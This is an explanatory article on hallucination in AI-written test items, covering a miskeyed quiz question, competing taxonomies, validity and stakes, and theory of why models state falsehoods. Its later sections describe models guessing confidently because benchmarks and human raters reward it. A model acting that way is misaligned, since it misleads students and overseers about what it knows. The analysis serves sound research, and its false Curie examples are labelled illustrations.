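# Hallucination in AI-Generated Text Used as Test Material

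## What hallucination is and what a test is made of

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that generate text. Their output sometimes includes false statements that read as fluently and confidently as true ones, a failure that researchers call hallucination. Teachers, test companies and examining boards now use these models to write reading passages, exam questions, answer keys and explanations. A false statement in any of these can make a student lose a mark or learn something untrue.

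A small case comes from two data science courses at Drexel University in 2025, for which An, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions*, had a model write quiz questions from the lecture notes. One question concerns a square table of numbers with the rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. A line of Python code keeps the last three rows and drops the last column, and the student must say what remains. The table has only three rows, so all of them stay, and the right answer is 1 2, 4 5, 7 8. The model offered these options:

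| Option | Rows | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| a | 7 8, then 4 5 | first row missing, order reversed |
| b | 1 2, then 7 8 | middle row missing |
| c | 4 5, then 7 8 | first row missing |
| d | 7 8, then 4 5, then 1 2 | order reversed |

None of them is right, so any answer key for this question is wrong. An and colleagues list the question among the drafts that fell short of their standard. They typically asked for at least fifteen questions to get five usable ones. Most of the faults they describe are more ordinary than this one, such as hints in the question or wrong options that nobody would choose.

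If the question had reached the class, a student who did the calculation correctly would not have found their answer among the options, and would have had to guess or doubt their correct work. Another student could have earned the point by luck. The courses gave immediate feedback after each attempt, which would have presented a wrong result as correct. The instructor might have concluded from the scores that the class had not understood the topic, and taught it again.

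### How a language model produces text

A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next, given the words so far. (Strictly, the unit is a token, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.) Von Davier (2019), in *Training Optimus Prime, M.D*, written at the National Board of Medical Examiners in Philadelphia, begins with the simplest version, a table that lists for each word in the vocabulary how likely every other word is to follow it. Such a model assumes that

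P(next word | all earlier words) = P(next word | last word)

and so ignores everything except the last word. A model that looks further back does better, but the table soon becomes impossible to fill. With a vocabulary of only 100 words and a memory of three, there are 100³ = 1,000,000 possible contexts, and each needs 99 probabilities of its own. Neural networks avoid the table. They compute the probabilities from a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which training fits to a large body of text. Current models use a design called the transformer, in which words far back in a long text can bear directly on the prediction.

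Training adjusts those numbers so as to make the following quantity small, where T is the number of words in the training text:

H = −(1/T) × the sum, over all T words, of log P(actual word | text before it)

H is small when the model gives high probability to the words people wrote. The formula does not measure whether those words were true, which matters for the causes of hallucination. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes two further stages of training. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses, then use reinforcement learning to favour the kind of response that human raters prefer.

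The program writes by picking a next word according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the step, so the order of the text matters. An and colleagues asked for each question in a fixed format, with the question first, then four options, the letter of the correct answer and an explanation. A model that follows this format has already written all four options when it reaches the letter. If none of them is right, the format still requires a letter and an explanation to go with it. Many newer models write out some working before the answer itself, which gives them a chance to solve the problem first.

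### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a fluent statement that a language model presents as true but that is false or unsupported by the source it should follow. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define it in nearly the same way. Support from the source matters for tests because generated questions are usually based on one, such as lecture notes, a textbook chapter or a reading passage. Another of the Drexel drafts asked about "arr.rank", supposedly a feature of the NumPy software that gives the number of dimensions of a table. The lectures never mentioned it, and the real feature is called ndim. An and colleagues use "hallucination" only for this kind of invention and classify the question about rows and columns as a "mistake". Under the wider definition above, both are hallucinations, and researchers use taxonomies to distinguish them.

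Hallucination differs from lying because its definition concerns only the statement, not belief or intent, whereas a liar believes one thing and says another in order to mislead. It also differs from a typing slip. A teacher who works out C but types B has the right answer in mind, and the explanation underneath will probably reveal the mistake. When a model hallucinates the key, the explanation may well agree with the error, since the model generates it with the key already in place. Fluent writing also makes errors harder to notice. Alansari and Luqman point out that the errors of older, cruder language models were easier to catch because so much of their output was plainly nonsense.

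Fiction on request is not hallucination either. *Automated Reading Passage Generation with OpenAI's Large Language Model* (2023) describes an attempt to generate passages for PIRLS, an international survey of reading among primary school children, which uses both stories and informational texts. An invented girl in a story is what the test developer asked for. An invented date in an informational text about a real explorer would be a hallucination, and children could tell the two kinds of invention apart only by the type of text. Alansari and Luqman concede that there is a grey zone, since writers looking for ideas sometimes value a model's inventions.

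Researchers disagree about whether "I don't know" counts as hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that it does not, and that only a confident wrong answer should count, because an expression of doubt at least warns the reader. They examined papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four said that their own work had done so. The stricter definition applies almost automatically to test material, because an answer key is a letter and the finished question omits any doubt the model might have expressed in conversation.

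The word "hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means perceiving something that is not there. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports the philosophical objection that a language model perceives nothing and generates text without regard to whether it is true. Some researchers prefer "fabrication", and others prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with false accounts without intending to deceive. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" only for one type of wrong answer. "Error" is too broad for tests, where it would also cover misprints and badly worded questions. "Hallucination" remains the usual term, and as defined above it does not imply that the model perceives anything.

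### The parts of an item

Test developers call a single question and everything that belongs to it an item. The item-writing guide of the medical examiners' board, NBME (2021), shows the parts of an example item. A 32-year-old man has had spreading weakness in his arms and legs for four days, starting ten days after a respiratory infection, and has lost his tendon reflexes. The item asks for the most likely diagnosis and lists five conditions. The part that poses the question is the stem. The option scored as correct is the key, here Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The other four options, including poliomyelitis, are distractors.

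NBME treats the description of the patient as part of the stem. In a reading test, the corresponding text is a separate passage that several items usually share, so one false sentence in it can affect more than one item. Practice material often adds an explanation of why the key is right and the distractors are wrong. Test takers see the explanation only after they have answered, when they are looking to learn from it.

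Distractors are deliberately wrong options, and they aren't hallucinations because nobody presents them as true. An item is faulty when a distractor is correct or when the key is incorrect, which makes the item miskeyed. This can be hard to see in the diagnosis item, because NBME ranks the five conditions from least to most likely, and the distractors need only be less likely than the key, not impossible. Anyone who knows Python can show that the Drexel item has no right answer, but showing that a medical item of this kind has the wrong key takes a reviewer who knows the field well enough to rank the options.

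### What a score is for

The items on a test are a sample from a larger field, and the score supports a conclusion about the whole field, such as that a student can handle tables of data or that a graduate knows enough medicine to treat patients. NBME advises using at least 100 multiple-choice items in a written exam to get reproducible scores.

Validity is how well that conclusion holds up. The glossary of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines it as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a given use. Validity therefore depends on the use as well as the test. A mathematics test might place pupils in the right course and still be a poor basis for awarding a diploma, so each use needs its own evidence. A faulty item weakens that evidence directly. A point on the Drexel item would not show whether a student can select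 rows and columns, because a student who can would be as likely to miss it as anyone else.

### From templates to whole items

Computers were producing test items long before language models could. The demand came largely from computerised tests that choose each question to suit the test taker. According to *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* (2024), such tests need a large stock of good items, partly so that the same ones do not appear too often. The older method was to have a program fill in the blanks in a template, or item model. *The interactive reading task* (2022) gives the example of a question about how many pieces result from cutting five fruits into thirds, in which the fruit, the number and the fraction can all change. The program can also calculate the answer key, so an expert who has checked the template has in effect checked every item it produces.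 But each template needs a skilled author, and the method suits arithmetic far better than reading, where most good questions fit only one passage.

Neural networks offered a way to generate test items without a template. Von Davier first trained one on about 3,000 statements from personality questionnaires. Much of its output was malformed or nearly copied from the training material, and in 2018 he thought practical use was years away. By 2019 he had retrained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on medical texts and got candidate distractors and passages that item writers could use as raw material. He now thought such tools might support the writers of high-stakes exams as early as 2021.

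*The interactive reading task* (2022) described a system that used GPT-3 to generate passages, questions, correct answers and distractors for the Duolingo English Test, an online test of English. The developers gave the model instructions and a few examples. To make distractors, they had it write other passages on similar subjects and used the main ideas and titles of those passages as wrong options for the original. A separate program estimated whether each comprehension question could be answered from its passage, but this did not test whether the passage was true. Human experts reviewed everything before hundreds of passages and thousands of questions went into the practice version of the test.

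Later systems automated more of the process. In *STAIR-AIG* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote the passage, the question and the choices in turn for critical-thinking items, and an expert reviewed the result. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) used o3-mini, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, to generate whole exams for college courses. The model wrote questions from the course materials and evaluated them until twenty had passed. The check on the answer key was a second pass by the same model, which discarded any question on which it disagreed with the original key and then kept the ten hardest. The exams were given to 1,208 students in 71 classes, and by the usual statistics the questions performed about as well as professionally written ones from a standardised statistics exam.

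Someone had to think a template through before it could produce any test items. Language models produce the items first, and people check them afterwards, if at all. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) says that generation has become dramatically easier, but that invented facts, inconsistent explanations and superficial distractors are now risks to look out for. The main US rulebook for testing, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, dates from 2014, before any of these models existed. AERA and NCME, two of the professional bodies behind it, were still inviting comments on a revision in 2026.

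### What depends on the score

How much a false statement matters depends partly on what people do with the test results. NCME calls a test high-stakes if its results have important, direct consequences for individuals, programmes or institutions, and low-stakes if the consequences are minor or indirect. NBME says higher-stakes tests need more evidence that their scores are reproducible and accurate.

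Practice quizzes like those at Drexel have low stakes. Students could repeat them as often as they liked, and a wrong key would not have lowered anyone's grade, but the feedback could still have taught students the wrong answer. Low stakes may even make this problem worse, since few teachers have the time to review a practice quiz as closely as a final exam. Classroom tests count towards grades and sometimes decide who moves up a year. The author is often a single teacher, who may know the subject very well but has no committee to catch mistakes.

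Large school surveys are harder to classify by stakes. A child who takes PIRLS gets no grade, but governments use the results to compare countries and judge their reading policies, so the stakes are for institutions. An error in a passage reaches every child who is given it, and if it remains after translation, it can affect the averages of many countries.

Licensing exams decide whether a person may practise a profession. Candidates must reach a fixed cut score to pass, so a single miskeyed item can change the result for someone close to it. AI-generated questions have already appeared in licensing exams, most prominently the California bar exam of February 2025.

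## Kinds of hallucination and how they apply to test material

Researchers were sorting hallucinations into kinds before ChatGPT appeared, and some of the names have changed meaning since. The differences are easiest to see on a single item. Suppose a language model writes a reading passage about the scientist Marie Curie, with the sentence "She won her first Nobel Prize in 1903 and her second in 1912." The second prize in fact came in 1911. The model then writes an item to go with the passage:

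- Stem: In which year did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?
- Options: (a) 1903, (b) 1907, (c) 1912, (d) 1921
- Key: (c)

The key agrees with the passage but is factually wrong. Suppose the model also drafts three sentences for the explanation. "Curie won her second prize in 1911" is true but contradicts the passage. "She was the first person to win two Nobel Prizes" is also true, but the passage doesn't mention it. "She shared the second prize with her husband Pierre" isn't in the passage either, and it is false, because the couple shared the first prize and Pierre died in 1906.

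### Contradicting the source or adding to it

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from research on automatic summaries, which can always be compared with a source document. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) took 500 BBC news articles and five one-sentence summaries of each, four by computer systems and one by a journalist. Trained annotators marked any words that the article did not support. The paper called a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresented something in the article. For example, one summary described Sadiq Khan as a former mayor of London when the article mentioned him only as a candidate's likely rival. A hallucination was extrinsic if it added information from outside the article. Another summary dated the mayoral election to 2016, which was correct but was not in the article.

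More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations. Most of these were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were factually wrong. Today's models are far better than those systems, so the figures are of historical interest, but researchers still disagree about whether to accept true additions. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept them where they improved a summary, and acknowledged that the field had no consensus.

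Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, gave the definitions that later papers usually quote. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In their example, the source says that the US approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives the approval year as 2021 is an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that says China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is an extrinsic one, because the source never mentions China. The survey notes that extrinsic hallucinations are not always wrong and can add useful background.

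By these definitions, the key to the Curie item is not a hallucination, since the passage supports it. The explanation with the correct year, 1911, is an intrinsic hallucination. The sentences about the first person to win two prizes and about Pierre are both extrinsic, although the first would teach the student something and the second would mislead them. If the model wrote the passage from memory, there is no source to check it against, and the scheme has no label for the original mistake.

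*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) defines intrinsic hallucination differently, as anything that doesn't follow logically from the source. If the source is "it is cold and wet", a paraphrase that changes "wet" to "windy" contains an intrinsic hallucination, but one that mentions only the cold is incomplete. By this definition, all three explanation sentences are intrinsic hallucinations.

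### Factuality and faithfulness

People often ask chatbots questions without supplying a document. Huang and colleagues argued that the older categories no longer suited this use, in which most hallucinations are errors of fact, and proposed two new ones. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them. A faithfulness hallucination departs from what the user supplied or from the rest of the model's answer.

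A factual contradiction gets a known fact wrong, such as crediting Thomas Edison with the telephone. A factual fabrication invents a claim with no factual basis, such as a "Parisian tiger" driven to extinction by the building of the Eiffel Tower. In a faithfulness hallucination, a model can ignore its instructions, for example by answering a question that the user wanted translated. It can also misreport a document or contradict its own reasoning, as when it correctly derives 2x = 8 but then concludes that x = 3.

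This scheme does have a label for the false date in the passage, "factual contradiction". The key repeats the error but is still faithful to the passage. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) describes this possibility, an answer that is factually wrong but faithful to a misleading source. Alansari and Luqman add that a factuality hallucination may be either intrinsic or extrinsic, so there is no simple way to translate between the two schemes.

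### The HalluLens redefinition

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for language models developed largely at Meta, keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but redefines the second. An intrinsic hallucination is still inconsistent with the input. An extrinsic hallucination is now inconsistent with the model's training data, and the input neither supports nor refutes it. Ziwei Ji, the first author of the 2022 survey, is also an author of *HalluLens*.

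Their examples concern the Summer Olympics. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 says that the latest Games took place in Tokyo. By late 2024 this is false, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it matches what the model learned. If the model names Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, the answer is an extrinsic hallucination. In another case, the user supplies a document that says the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where the document says they were held. The answer "Paris" is true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

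Under the new definition, a test developer can't look up whether the year 1912 in the Curie passage is an extrinsic hallucination. It is one if all the model's training data gives the year as 1911, but not if some web page in that data gives 1912, because Bang and colleagues exempt anything that any part of the training data supports. Developers of commercial models rarely publish that data in full, and HalluLens itself uses Wikipedia as a stand-in.

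The literature now uses "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" in incompatible ways. The review *Text Generation* (2024) classes conflicts with the training data as "intrinsic". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines "extrinsic" as HalluLens does, but illustrates it with the Chinese vaccine trials, which the 2022 survey classed as extrinsic only because the source did not mention them.

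The following table applies the three main schemes to the Curie material.

| Statement | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Bang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage: second prize in 1912 | no source to compare with | factuality | extrinsic, unless the training data contains 1912 |
| Key: 1912 | none | factuality | none |
| Explanation: second prize in 1911 | intrinsic | faithfulness | intrinsic |
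| Explanation: first person to win two | extrinsic | none | none, or intrinsic if the explanation must keep to the passage |
| Explanation: shared with Pierre | extrinsic | factuality | extrinsic |

Classifications differ most for the sentence about the first person to win two prizes. It is an extrinsic hallucination under Ji and colleagues' definitions, an intrinsic one under Gogoulou and colleagues', and not a hallucination under Huang and colleagues'.

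### Whether a factual error is a hallucination

The HalluLens definition rests on a wider claim that factuality and hallucination are separate problems. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) made an early case for this in *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* by listing outputs that have one fault without the other. If a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris, which is known for the Eiffel Tower", they count the answer as a hallucination because nobody asked about the tower, even though the whole answer is true. They count "I don't know" as a factuality failure but not a hallucination. *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) also treats the two as distinct, but acknowledges that people sometimes use the words interchangeably.

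Bang and colleagues give two practical reasons for separating hallucination from factuality. First, judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, which can be hard to find and is sometimes controversial, whereas judging hallucination, as they define it, requires only the material the model had. Second, the remedies differ. Training a model to decline when it is unsure reduces hallucination but teaches it no new facts, while letting it look things up supplies them. They cite *Factuality challenges in the era of large language models* in support, although its abstract notes that people commonly call false or misleading output "hallucinations", a usage that Bang and colleagues want to change.

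The reply comes from Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. They argue that every definition compares a statement with some reference, and that the disputes arise because researchers leave the reference unstated. Their definition has three main ingredients:

- W, the reference world, which may be a document, a database or the real world;
- P, a conflict policy, which settles which source wins when sources disagree;
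- T, a function that labels each claim c, made in response to an input x, as true, false or unknown.

An output is a hallucination if it makes at least one claim c for which T(x, c) = false, given W and P. Factual error is the case in which W is the real world. Their opening example is a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A model asked where Holmes lives answers that he is fictional and has no real address. This answer is false if W is the passage and true if W is the real world. Similarly, in the Curie example, 1912 is true and 1911 is false if W is the passage, and the reverse holds if W is the historical record.

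Liu and colleagues say they intend the definition to cover only errors in the model's picture of the world, and to exclude cases where training has rewarded a confident answer despite the model's uncertainty. But the formula depends only on the claims in the output, so it counts a confident false statement as a hallucination whatever the cause. They also acknowledge that someone has to choose W and P, and that the choice may be subjective when sources disagree.

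For test material, their approach is more useful than the HalluLens distinction, which helps a developer decide whether a model needs better information or should decline to answer more often. A student who reads that Curie won in 1912 is misinformed either way, and the item's reviewers cannot find out what was in the training data. Choosing a reference is also easier for a test than for a chatbot, since a stem that begins "According to the passage" already specifies one.

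The definition also affects how to read published hallucination rates. Agnimo and colleagues observe that comparing results across benchmarks partly means comparing definitions. A model that rarely departs from a document when summarising it may still get dates wrong when it writes a passage from memory.

### Finer types of error

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, divide the categories of Huang and colleagues into eleven types. Four of them concern factuality:

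| Type | Meaning | Example in test material |
|---|---|---|
| Recall error | one simple fact is wrong | a passage that dates Curie's second prize to 1912 |
| Inference error | the model muddles several facts, people or periods | an explanation that has Pierre share the second prize, as he did the first |
| Invented entity | a thing, name or concept that does not exist | a "Warsaw Radium Medal" that Curie supposedly won |
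| False attribution | an invented claim or quotation about something real, which reliable sources neither confirm nor directly refute | a remark about fame that Curie never made |

The other seven types concern faithfulness. An output may perform the wrong kind of task, break a requirement such as length or format, contradict the input, add baseless information, leave out something necessary, contradict itself or fall into repetition. Several of these involve no false statement. An item with three options when the developer asked for four is defective, but most people would not call it a hallucination. Self-contradiction matters more for tests, because when the key is 1912 and the explanation gives 1911, at least one of them is wrong. Here 1911 is correct, so a reviewer who changed the explanation to match the key would remove the only correct date in the item.

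The finer types are useful because some are much harder to catch than others. Xu and colleagues trained a fairly small model to detect and classify errors, most of which they had GPT-4o insert into correct texts. They scored the model using F1, which here runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed errors and false alarms. They then repeated the test with a relevant Wikipedia paragraph added to each case.

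| Type | Detector alone | With a Wikipedia paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | 81 | 98 |
| False attribution | 70 | 88 |
| Recall error | 36 | 38 |
| Inference error | 27 | 52 |

The detector often marked recall and inference errors as correct, mainly because it lacked background knowledge. A larger model would have more of it, and planted errors may differ from natural ones, so the scores don't apply to current systems. The order of the scores is still plausible. An invented medal looks odd to anyone who searches for it, but a wrong year such as 1912 looks ordinary, so a reader has to know or look up the right one to catch it.

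### Distractors and fiction

All these schemes classify text that a model offers as a true or faithful answer, but distractors are false on purpose. A program that checked every option in the Curie item against an encyclopedia would flag 1903, 1907 and 1921 as errors, and it would also flag the distractors in every other good multiple-choice item in the test.

In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) dealt with both hallucinations and deliberate falsehoods. They collected 4,000 Arabic questions on history, science, geography and Islamic knowledge, had a model answer each in its own words, and labelled those answers as hallucinated or not. Subject experts also wrote six options for every question, one correct and five deliberately false but similar in style. The false options got no hallucination label, but reviewers checked that each question had exactly one defensible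 answer. The model's own answers counted as hallucinated if they included a wrong date or an invented quotation, even when the main answer was correct. An explanation in test material deserves the same treatment, so one that gives the right letter but includes a false sentence about Pierre still counts as hallucinated.

Fiction causes a similar difficulty. Xu and colleagues exclude creative fiction from their category of fabrication, and count added information as baseless only where the task requires the model to keep to its source. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that creative writing may need invented additions, but only if they agree with general knowledge of the world and introduce no falsehoods. Taken literally, that condition would exclude stories that depart from real-world facts, such as one in which a wolf talks.

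Wang and colleagues give an example of a hallucination without a factual error. A user asks for a fairy tale in which a rabbit and a wolf become friends, and the model writes one about a rabbit and a dog. For a reading test, this story may work as well as the one requested. But if the model then writes an item asking who befriends the rabbit, and takes the key from the original request, the key will be "the wolf" and children who correctly answer "the dog" will lose the mark.

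### Asking what the test presents as true

A simpler approach is to ask whether each part of an item is false where the test treats it as true. This keeps Liu and colleagues' idea of a stated reference and adds the role each part plays in the test.

| Part | What the test presents as true | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Informational passage | its statements | the world |
| Story | its events, within the story | the story, and the world for real people and dates |
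| Stem | whatever it takes for granted | the passage or the world, depending on the wording |
| Key | that this is the best answer | the same reference as the stem |
| Distractor | that this is not the best answer | the same reference as the stem |
| Explanation | its statements, including the reasons against each distractor | the passage for claims about the passage, otherwise the world |

In the Curie item, the passage fails. The key also fails if the stem simply asks when Curie won, but it passes if the stem or the instructions say to answer from the passage. In that case the item measures reading as intended, and the false date is a fault only in the passage. Whether such a fault does harm is a question for the evidence on reading passages. The three ordinary distractors pass because the test presents them as wrong, and they are wrong.

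Now suppose that option (b) is 1911 instead of 1907. The model generated it as a distractor, but it happens to be true. If the stem asks about history, a student who knows the subject chooses (b) and loses the mark, so the item is miskeyed. If the stem says "According to the passage", (b) is a legitimate wrong answer, but it penalises students who rely on what they already know.

A distractor that happens to be true can also spoil an item that contains no false sentences. Suppose the stem asks which element Curie discovered, the key is polonium and one distractor is radium. Curie and her husband discovered both, so a fact-checker would approve both "Curie discovered polonium" and "Curie discovered radium". The error is in the scoring, which treats radium as wrong. It's a stretch to call this a hallucination unless an explanation states that Curie did not discover radium, but asking what the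 test implies about each option still reveals the error.

A negative stem reverses which options should be true. If the stem asks which statement about Curie is not true, the key must be false and the distractors true, so a check that assumes every key is true would wrongly reject the item. If an item asks for the most likely diagnosis, the check only needs to confirm that the key is more likely than each distractor.

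The question doesn't settle every case. Suppose the passage quotes Curie on fame, and a reviewer can't find the remark in her writings or in any biography. Xu and colleagues would class the quotation as a false attribution if it was invented. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, a claim that the reference neither confirms nor refutes is "unknown", not a hallucination. The reviewer can't show that Curie never said it, but can reasonably ask for a source and cut the quotation if there isn't one.

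## Why language models state falsehoods

An invented remark by Marie Curie need not come from an error in the training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a language model would state falsehoods even if everything it learned from were true. The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

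They argue that the errors arise in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and persist through later training because of the way developers score models.

### Generating and judging

The first half rests on the idea that generating valid text is at least as hard as judging whether a text is valid. A program that writes only true statements about birthdays must be able to tell true statements from false ones. If it can't, some of what it writes will be false.

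To make this exact, let V be the set of plausible texts that are valid and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error. The training data is a sample from a larger body of text, all of it valid. Now imagine a test of judgement in which half the texts come from that larger body and half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to label a text valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

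err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err_judge is the share of the test that the model labels wrongly.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ compares two shares of the texts labelled valid, their share of the model's output and their share of real text, and is the gap between them.

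The proof treats the two possible labeling mistakes separately. If the model labels an error as valid, it generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|. The same error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so its share of the output is at least twice its share of the test. The other mistake is labeling valid texts as errors. Suppose these texts make up a share q of real text, and so q/2 of the test. When δ is zero, texts the model labels as errors also make up a share q of its output. Valid texts among them account for at most |V|/|E| of the output, because there are only |V| valid texts and the model generates each text it labels as an error with a probability of 1/|E| or less. At least q − |V|/|E| of the output is therefore false.

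The bound can be calculated for a person whose birthday never appears in the training data, leaving aside "I don't know" as an answer for now. One date is valid and 364 are errors. With no information about the birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date as an error. It is right about the 364 wrong dates but wrong about the true one, which makes up half the test, so err_judge is 0.5. It labels nothing as valid, so δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the model picks a wrong date at about the same rate.

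A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. The bound allows this because δ is large for such a model, which puts all its probability on a reply that is much rarer in real text. If δ were well above zero, multiplying the probabilities of all the texts labelled valid by one common factor would lower H, the quantity that pretraining reduces. Pretraining therefore tends to make δ small and leave the model calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match real frequencies. OpenAI found GPT-4 well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, and less so after reinforcement learning. The bound therefore matters most for base models, which have had only pretraining.

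### Facts that appear only once

Learning thousands of birthdays doesn't help a model work out another, because birthdays follow no pattern. Models rarely make mistakes in spelling and grammar, which do follow patterns. For patternless facts, Kalai and colleagues tie the error rate to the singleton rate (sr), the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

The link comes from a method of Alan Turing's for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many of the names in a sample turn up only once, there are probably many others that did not turn up at all, and the share of single appearances is a good estimate of the chance that the next name will be new. A model asked for a new person's birthday has to guess or abstain. With N training examples, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

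err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. Suppose 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once and N is a billion. The second and third terms are each about half a percentage point, so a calibrated base model gets at least 19% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues ignore the small terms and say 20%. They also describe an algorithm that comes close to this minimum, so nobody can raise the bound by much.

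Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on simple models that predict each word from only the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film facts, such as who starred in what, and varied how often facts recurred. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which deliberately worsened calibration by making a model overconfident about those facts, reduced hallucination by up to 40%. The same approach worked in six of the eight configurations they tried. They treat the bound as a guide to the direction of the effect, because the exact numbers varied widely between models.

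Country capitals appear often in training data, and models rarely get them wrong. Models should be nearly as reliable about Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes. A generated passage about the founder of a village school is more likely to contain wrong dates, since the correct ones may appear in only one local newspaper.

Rarity does not explain every error. Books and articles are mentioned in many places, yet models have often invented references to them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. Some models also miscount letters because they process text in tokens. When Kalai and colleagues asked in 2025 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells out its working, correctly answered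 1. Models can also repeat errors in their training data.

### Why guessing pays

Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues blame the errors that remain on benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. Even a random guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. Students also learn to guess in exams that don't penalize wrong answers.

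A penalty changes the calculation. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1, and abstention still earns 0. Then

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) If a model has an even chance of being right, its average score for answering is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so it should abstain.

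| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave for a passable answer containing a hallucination.

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models from 2025 on 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly all of them, getting 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it made more than three times as many errors.

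In a test of a simple remedy, four newer models answered each question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, which fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. Developers who care about accuracy scores therefore have a reason not to adopt it. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the remedy raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models without the remedy scored less than the zero they would have got by never answering.

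The experiment shows that accuracy scores favour models that guess. Kalai and colleagues changed the instructions and the scoring but not the training, so their results do not show how much of the guessing in released models comes from those scores.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive account altogether. It argues that a transformer always has to produce a next word, so incentives can change the style of its output but not whether it produces any. This overlooks that "I don't know" is also output. A model that declines 63% of questions still produces words when it declines, without stating a falsehood.

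### What human raters prefer

Benchmarks have answer keys, but much of the later training relies on people who compare responses and choose the one they like better. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well with it. A rater who does not look up a date cannot tell a real one from an invented one.

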